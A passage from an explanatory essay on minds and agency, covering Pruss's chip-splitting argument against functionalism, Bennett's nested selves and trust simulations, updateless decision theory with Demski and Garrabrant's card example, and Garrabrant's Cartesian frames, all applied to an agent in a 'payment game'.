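A functionalist could object that a mind can't contain another mind. Pruss replies that if we replaced a tiny part of someone's brain with a tiny person who did the same job, the larger mind would presumably continue. The functionalist could also object that two separate halves don't form one system. Pruss imagines connecting the two minds' inputs to each other, and also their outputs, so that they always match. The two now look like one system, but joining two people's senses and muscles doesn't seem to create a third person. Or the functionalist could accept that two perfectly matched duplicates are one mind. But if they later diverge, there will be two, and how many minds exist now shouldn't depend on what happens later.

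His most persuasive case starts with one electronic mind. We double every chip and wire, then cut the connections between the two sets one junction at a time, leaving only the shared inputs and outputs. None of the cuts changes what the machine does. At the end there seem to be two minds, and a functionalist has to count the whole system as a mind too. If she thinks the original mind disappeared, she has to identify the cut that ended it.

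The argument is weakest in its use of a broken state. If each part has 10 states, a pair has 100 combinations, and Pruss classes the 90 mismatched ones as broken. A functionalist could reject a description that leaves out so much of what the system could do, though computers also have physical states that their designers leave unlabelled. The argument also assumes that the parts are deterministic. Two chips that each make random choices wouldn't stay matched, and Pruss has no version of the argument that covers them.

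None of this affects an agent that considers only what each output pays in the payment game. The number of minds does matter to an agent that divides its probabilities among them or values its copies separately.

### Selves inside selves

An agent can consistently have several selves if each one contains a model of the others' viewpoint. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) describes three. A *first-order self* distinguishes events the agent causes from events it only observes. A *second-order self* is the agent's model of how an audience models the agent. A *third-order self* adds another level of nesting, and Bennett connects it with the ability to commit to future behaviour in a way that others can recognise. These selves are layers in one model of a social world, so they don't conflict in the way that AND and OR do.

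The second-order self is useful when an agent is unsure how others will read its output. In one of Bennett's simulations, a speaker sends a symbol to a listener through an unfamiliar decoder chosen from a known list. A speaker that assumed the decoder was the one it had trained with succeeded in about 19% of cases. A speaker that first sent two well-chosen test signals and watched the results succeeded in about 93%, close to the 96% for a speaker that knew the decoder.

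The agent in the payment game could do the same. If it doesn't know whether a machine uses the AND or the OR threshold, it can find out by outputting Medium once, which an AND machine will read as 0 and an OR machine as 1. A test can settle this uncertainty, but not the agent's uncertainty about which of the two computations it "really" is.

Bennett's third-order self concerns trust. In his simulated games, one player decides whether to trust another, who may be able to exploit that trust. When the other player could make a promise without giving up any payoff, nobody trusted it, except in a variant where some players were honest by nature. When it could give up some payoff to remove its own option of exploiting, the rate of trust was 44% in games with a horizon of one round and 95% in games with a horizon of five. Bennett states a theorem that such a binding move requires a third-order self.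 This is a strong requirement, since a time lock on a safe also removes an option without modelling anyone. He bases the link between these selves and consciousness on arguments in his earlier papers, not on the simulations.

### Choosing a policy without an identity

An agent that can bind itself may do better by choosing a whole policy in advance than by choosing each act separately. *Updateless decision theory* makes this a general rule, under which an agent should do whatever it would have committed itself to doing before it learned which situation it was in.

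On the MIRI site, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a High or a Low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that the card is High. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars, and Bob does best by being honest. If Alice shows a Low card, $p$ is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, and she loses a dollar whenever she gets a High card. Her average loss over both cards is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. So she should hide even a Low card, although showing it would save her money that time.

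In the payment game, an agent would list the possible policies, work out what the machines would pay under each, and adopt the best. It doesn't have to decide whether it is AND, OR or the three-level table. Since both machines respond to the output, the totals are 8, 0 and 10, and the agent outputs High. If the OR machine pays 12, the agent outputs Low.

One problem is that the earlier self has to foresee every situation. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a realistic embedded agent's earlier self could do this, because the agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self doesn't know enough to settle them all in advance.

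Which policies an agent appears to have can also depend on the description. Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) define an event as *observable* if, for any two acts, the agent has an act that matches the first when the event happens and the second when it doesn't. In one example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will be rainy or sunny. Sunshine isn't observable, because the agent has no act that means "carry the umbrella only if it rains". If a coarser description omits whether the agent carried an umbrella on a sunny day, always carrying it becomes indistinguishable from carrying it only if it rains. Sunshine then becomes observable, although the agent has learned nothing about the weather. An agent that plans using the coarser description would think it had a more flexible policy than it does.

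Which computation the agent takes itself to be running can also matter when its payoff depends on other systems. Suppose the machines are no longer wired to the agent. The AND machine now pays according to the output of an ordinary AND gate in another city, and the OR machine according to an ordinary OR gate in a third. Both gates receive signals corresponding to the agent's inputs. To compare policies, the agent must decide which gates would behave differently if its policy were different. If it considers only physical effects, neither would, and every policy earns the same amount. If it thinks that anything computing its function would change along with it, it must decide whether it computes AND, OR or both. If a record showed that an engineer copied one gate from the agent's design and built the other independently, the agent would have a reason to treat the two differently.
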